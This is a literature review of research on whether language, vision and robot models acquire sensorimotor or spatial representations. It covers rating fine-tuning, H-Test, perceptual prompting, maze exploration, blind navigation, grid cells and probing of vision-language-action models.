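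Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, report results that make the ratings even harder to interpret. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a model that accepts images as well as text, and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between its ratings of how visual words are and people's ratings. They then trained it further on human ratings and tested it on a separate set of words. Over all eleven sensory and motor scales, the similarity between the model's arrangement of words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised this similarity to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also improved the match on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

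The model gained no senses or limbs during this training, so scores are weak evidence of whether a model has something only a body can provide. Training on questions and answers about the same subject barely improved the ratings, and on five of the eleven scales it did not improve them at all. This suggests that much of the gain came from learning how people use a rating scale.

Wu and colleagues describe the result as a move towards more "embodied" representations, which seems to overstate it. Someone who lost her sense of smell years ago can still say that people experience roses by smelling them. Ratings like these are judgements about experience, so they can be used to measure how accurate those judgements are, but they are little evidence of the format of the internal states that produce them.

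Language models differ from people more when the task is less guided. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models to repeat two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. People tend to mention feelings, social situations and things they can sense or do. The models' answers differed from people's by a wide and consistent margin. The study also used sparse dictionaries to search Google's Gemma models, and found some features related to the senses, inner states and social life. Dictionaries alone can't establish that these features are real. If they are, the models contain some of the relevant content but don't use it as people do when they describe a concept.

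### How letters look and sound

Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, examine whether language models know what the writing they process looks like. In their opening example, a chatbot correctly described the letter H as two vertical lines joined by a horizontal one, but denied that the top half matches the bottom half when the letter is folded across the middle.

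H-Test has ten sorting tasks. In each, a model gets 50 short texts labelled A or B and has to label 200 new ones without being told the rule. In one task the A texts contain a stray capital letter. In others they rhyme, end in "ly", read the same backwards or repeat a word. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and five of the six text-only models averaged between 45 and 52. The sixth, Claude 2, averaged 60. Larger models from the same families did little better, and asking models to reason step by step usually made them worse.

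Lee and Lim conclude that these properties of language are blind spots for a system without senses. But a blind person reading Braille could do almost all the tasks, so most of them test access to characters rather than sight. Models lack that access because their architecture takes in tokens, which hide the letters. In the repeated-word task, a phrase such as "fast fast" normally contains the same token twice, so the repetition is present in the input. Yet Claude 2 scored only 53 per cent on this task and GPT-3.5 scored 50.5, probably because they failed to work out the rule. Claude 2 did better on rhyme, the one task that depends on sound, scoring 77.5 per cent.

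GPT-4 scored over 80 per cent on the test at first. Lee and Lim could not reproduce this a few weeks later, but GPT-4o then did about as well. Both models had trained on images, which could explain their scores, but Lee and Lim could not account for the improvement when they compared open models with and without image training.

These scores are from 2023 and 2024, and there seem to be no published H-Test results for 2026 models. The older models were inaccurate on certain tasks. A test of whether a model represents the *look* of a letter would have to use shapes that its training text doesn't describe, such as an H with its left side hidden.

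### Prompts to see or hear

If text contains traces of what its writers saw and heard, the right prompt might bring them out. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested this in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* with Qwen3, a family of language models trained on text. They gave a model captions of pictures and either asked it to imagine *seeing* what the caption described, asked it to imagine *hearing* it, or gave no such cue. They compared the model's activations for the captions with the activations that the pictures produced in DINOv2, a network trained only on images. They made the same comparison for sounds, using captioned recordings and BEATs, an audio network.

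The comparison looks at neighbours. For each caption *i*, one finds the *k* other captions with the most similar activations in the language model, and the *k* pictures most similar to picture *i* in the vision network. With *n* captions,

alignment = (1/*n*) Σ (number of shared neighbours of *i*) ÷ *k*

If *k* is 10 and each item has two neighbours in common on average, the alignment is 0.2.

The cue to see raised the alignment with the vision network and lowered it with the audio network, and the cue to hear did the reverse. Wang and colleagues found this effect only when they let the model continue each caption for 128 tokens and averaged its activations over the continuation. When they used only the activations for the prompt and caption, the cues lowered the alignment.

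In one example, the caption names nasi goreng Pattaya, a dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, the model writes about where people eat it, and the caption's neighbours include a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, the model writes about rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours are other plates of food.

Alignment fell when the researchers rewrote the continuations without sensory words. It also fell when they added ten random visual words to each caption, so the details must suit the scene. The model therefore supplies visual information that the caption leaves out. In another experiment, a text-only model answered yes-or-no questions about images from captions alone. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent.

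"Perceive" is nevertheless a misleading word for this, because perception depends on the scene itself and the model's continuation depends only on a sentence about it. The added details come from what the model has learned about such things in general, so it could not find out if this particular omelette were burnt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cues may encourage the model to invent details. Telling the model to "describe" a scene could also produce better alignment than telling it to "imagine" the scene, so the benefit comes from writing a description.

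The experiment weakens the idea that learning from text gives a network a different format of representation from learning from pictures, because the two arrangements partly agree, and agree more in larger models. It can't rule the idea out, since two systems can have the same neighbours and differ in everything else. The vision network, DINOv2, is also not an example of embodied sight, because it learned from still photographs, without moving.

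### Movement as information and as choice

An animal that moves itself has at least two things that the kitten in the basket lacked: a signal of its own movements and some control over what it sees next. Researchers can supply each of these to a network separately.

*Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* was modelled on the kitten carousel experiment. The researchers used video from a camera on a moving car, together with a record of the car's movements. They trained an image network so that the same movement, such as a left turn, would always change its activations in a predictable way. The resulting features were better for recognising scenes in ordinary photographs. Like the kitten carried in the basket, the network did not produce the movement itself, but it was given a record of it.

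Much robot learning now relies on recordings made while a person steered the robot by remote control. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) applies the kitten comparison to these robots. Unlike the passive kitten, such a robot can receive the motor commands along with the images, if the operator used the same controls as the robot.

Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, varied the choice of path. Their agent moved through a simulated maze that branched like a tree, with 127 places and a reward at one of the end points. It had no view of the maze. At each step it received a label for its present place and went left, right or back, while a recurrent network learned to predict the next place and the chance of a reward there. When exploring, it favoured the move with the greatest expected information gain:

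gain = uncertainty about the move beforehand − expected uncertainty after seeing where it leads

If the first quantity is 2 and the second is 0.5, the gain is 1.5. At other times the agent headed for places where it expected a reward. At each step, a single number, *p*, set the probability of switching from exploring to seeking reward. Every agent had the same maze, network and training objective.

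Agents that only explored became the best at predicting where a move would lead. Their activations formed an orderly, branching layout that followed depth in the maze, with outward and return journeys in different regions. This layout became less orderly as *p* increased. Agents with a *p* of about 0.025 to 0.05 reached the reward fastest. Those that sought it more often relied on incomplete maps and seldom visited places where they could have corrected those maps.

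Here behaviour did affect accuracy and how well relations among the network's states matched relations among places, which is close to a difference in format. But agents that explored also encountered a greater variety of moves, so the cause could be the more varied data, regardless of whether the agent chose its own path.

The second half of the study supports that explanation, though the paper doesn't put it this way. The researchers trained the same network on the recorded paths of thirsty mice in a real maze of the same design, so the network no longer chose its own path. It still developed an orderly layout from the paths of mice that explored widely, but a poorer one from the paths of mice that kept to a few routes. Nobody recorded from the mice's brains, so these layouts are only the network's. A varied path and a record of its turns were enough to produce an orderly layout. Letting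 the network choose its own path is a good way to get a varied one, but it does not seem to be the only way.

An earlier study, *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019), compared networks trained on single images with moving agents that played a hiding game in simulated rooms. The agents learned to combine views over time and showed an elementary grasp of free space and of how objects relate to one another, while the networks trained on single images did not. Having a body may have contributed to what the agents learned to represent, but they also had a recurrent memory and received sequences of images. A fairer comparison would use a motionless network with the same memory, trained on recordings of the same games.

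### Maps without vision and grids without a body

Agents can learn quite detailed spatial information without sight. In 2023 Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained "blind" agents to reach a given point in simulated buildings. The agents sensed only their own movement, so they could detect a wall only by failing to move forward. In unfamiliar buildings, they reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time, mostly by following walls, but they took much less direct routes than agents with vision.

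The agents' memory contained a map, although nothing in the design required one. The memory's activations held enough information to reconstruct much of the layout of the free space. A second agent, given the first agent's memory from the end of a journey, took shortcuts past the first agent's detours. The memory drew on about 1,000 earlier steps.

In this task, removing vision made navigation less efficient but did not remove the spatial content. Removing movement would have left the agent with nothing to learn from, so the result favours the view that movement matters. By the criteria set out at the start, though, the map is more like memory than perception, because it represents corridors that the agent left hundreds of steps earlier.

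A network's success at navigating reveals little about how it represents space. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning* (2024) examined which locations individual units in navigation agents responded to, and reported that the representations kept developing after the agents' behaviour had stopped changing.

The boldest claim about format concerns grid cells, which are found in the brains of rats and other mammals. Each cell becomes active when the animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced points, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, and separately Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks to keep track of position from speed and direction alone. Some of the units developed grid-like patterns of activity. The results suggested that any system that has to keep track of its own movement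 will develop the same format that evolved in mammals.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in 2022 by training thousands of such networks with different settings. Nearly all learned to track position, but only a small proportion developed grid-like units. The result depended heavily on how the modeller encoded the correct position during training. Grids appeared when each output unit had to be active at one location and suppressed in a ring around it, but were rare with other plausible codes. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that this dependence is not arbitrary, because a mathematical theory predicts which codes will produce grids.

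Both sides can be right. The theory explains when grids appear, but a modeller still has to supply a code of the right kind, because training a network to track movement does not provide one. A network that learns to track movement will reliably represent position, but the format of that representation depends on other choices. These networks also had no bodies, and their "movement" was a list of speeds and angles from a simulated path.

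### Inside robot models

Dreyfus expected networks to need robot bodies like ours before they could acquire our skills, and some networks now control robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements of a robot arm. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recorded demonstrations.

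In 2025 Hong Lu and colleagues trained linear probes on OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. The probes decoded the properties and relations of objects and the state of the current action with over 90 per cent accuracy in most layers. The researchers had expected information about objects to appear in earlier layers than information about actions, as it would if perception came before decision in the network, but they did not find that order. This might appeal to followers of Merleau-Ponty, who deny that perceiving and acting are separate stages. However, probes show only what information is available in a layer, and OpenVLA receives its instruction along with the image, so it has information about both objects and actions from the start.

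Bear Häon and colleagues went further in the same year by changing the activations. In OpenVLA and another open model, π0, they looked for activation directions associated with words about speed and direction of movement. When they strengthened these while the robot was working, it moved differently, both in simulation and on a real arm. A component linked to a word like "fast" can therefore also influence how fast an arm moves. This role in both language and action is some evidence of a concept. It is also evidence that content learned from text survives training on a robot and affects what the robot does.

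Neither study shows that the arm changed the format of the model's representations. The web-trained model may already have had the same directions, and the demonstrations provided more data as well as a connection to a body. The demonstrations also came from people, who decided what to reach for and what counted as success. A robot model may therefore learn what matters in a scene from its human operators, much as a language model learns it from writers.
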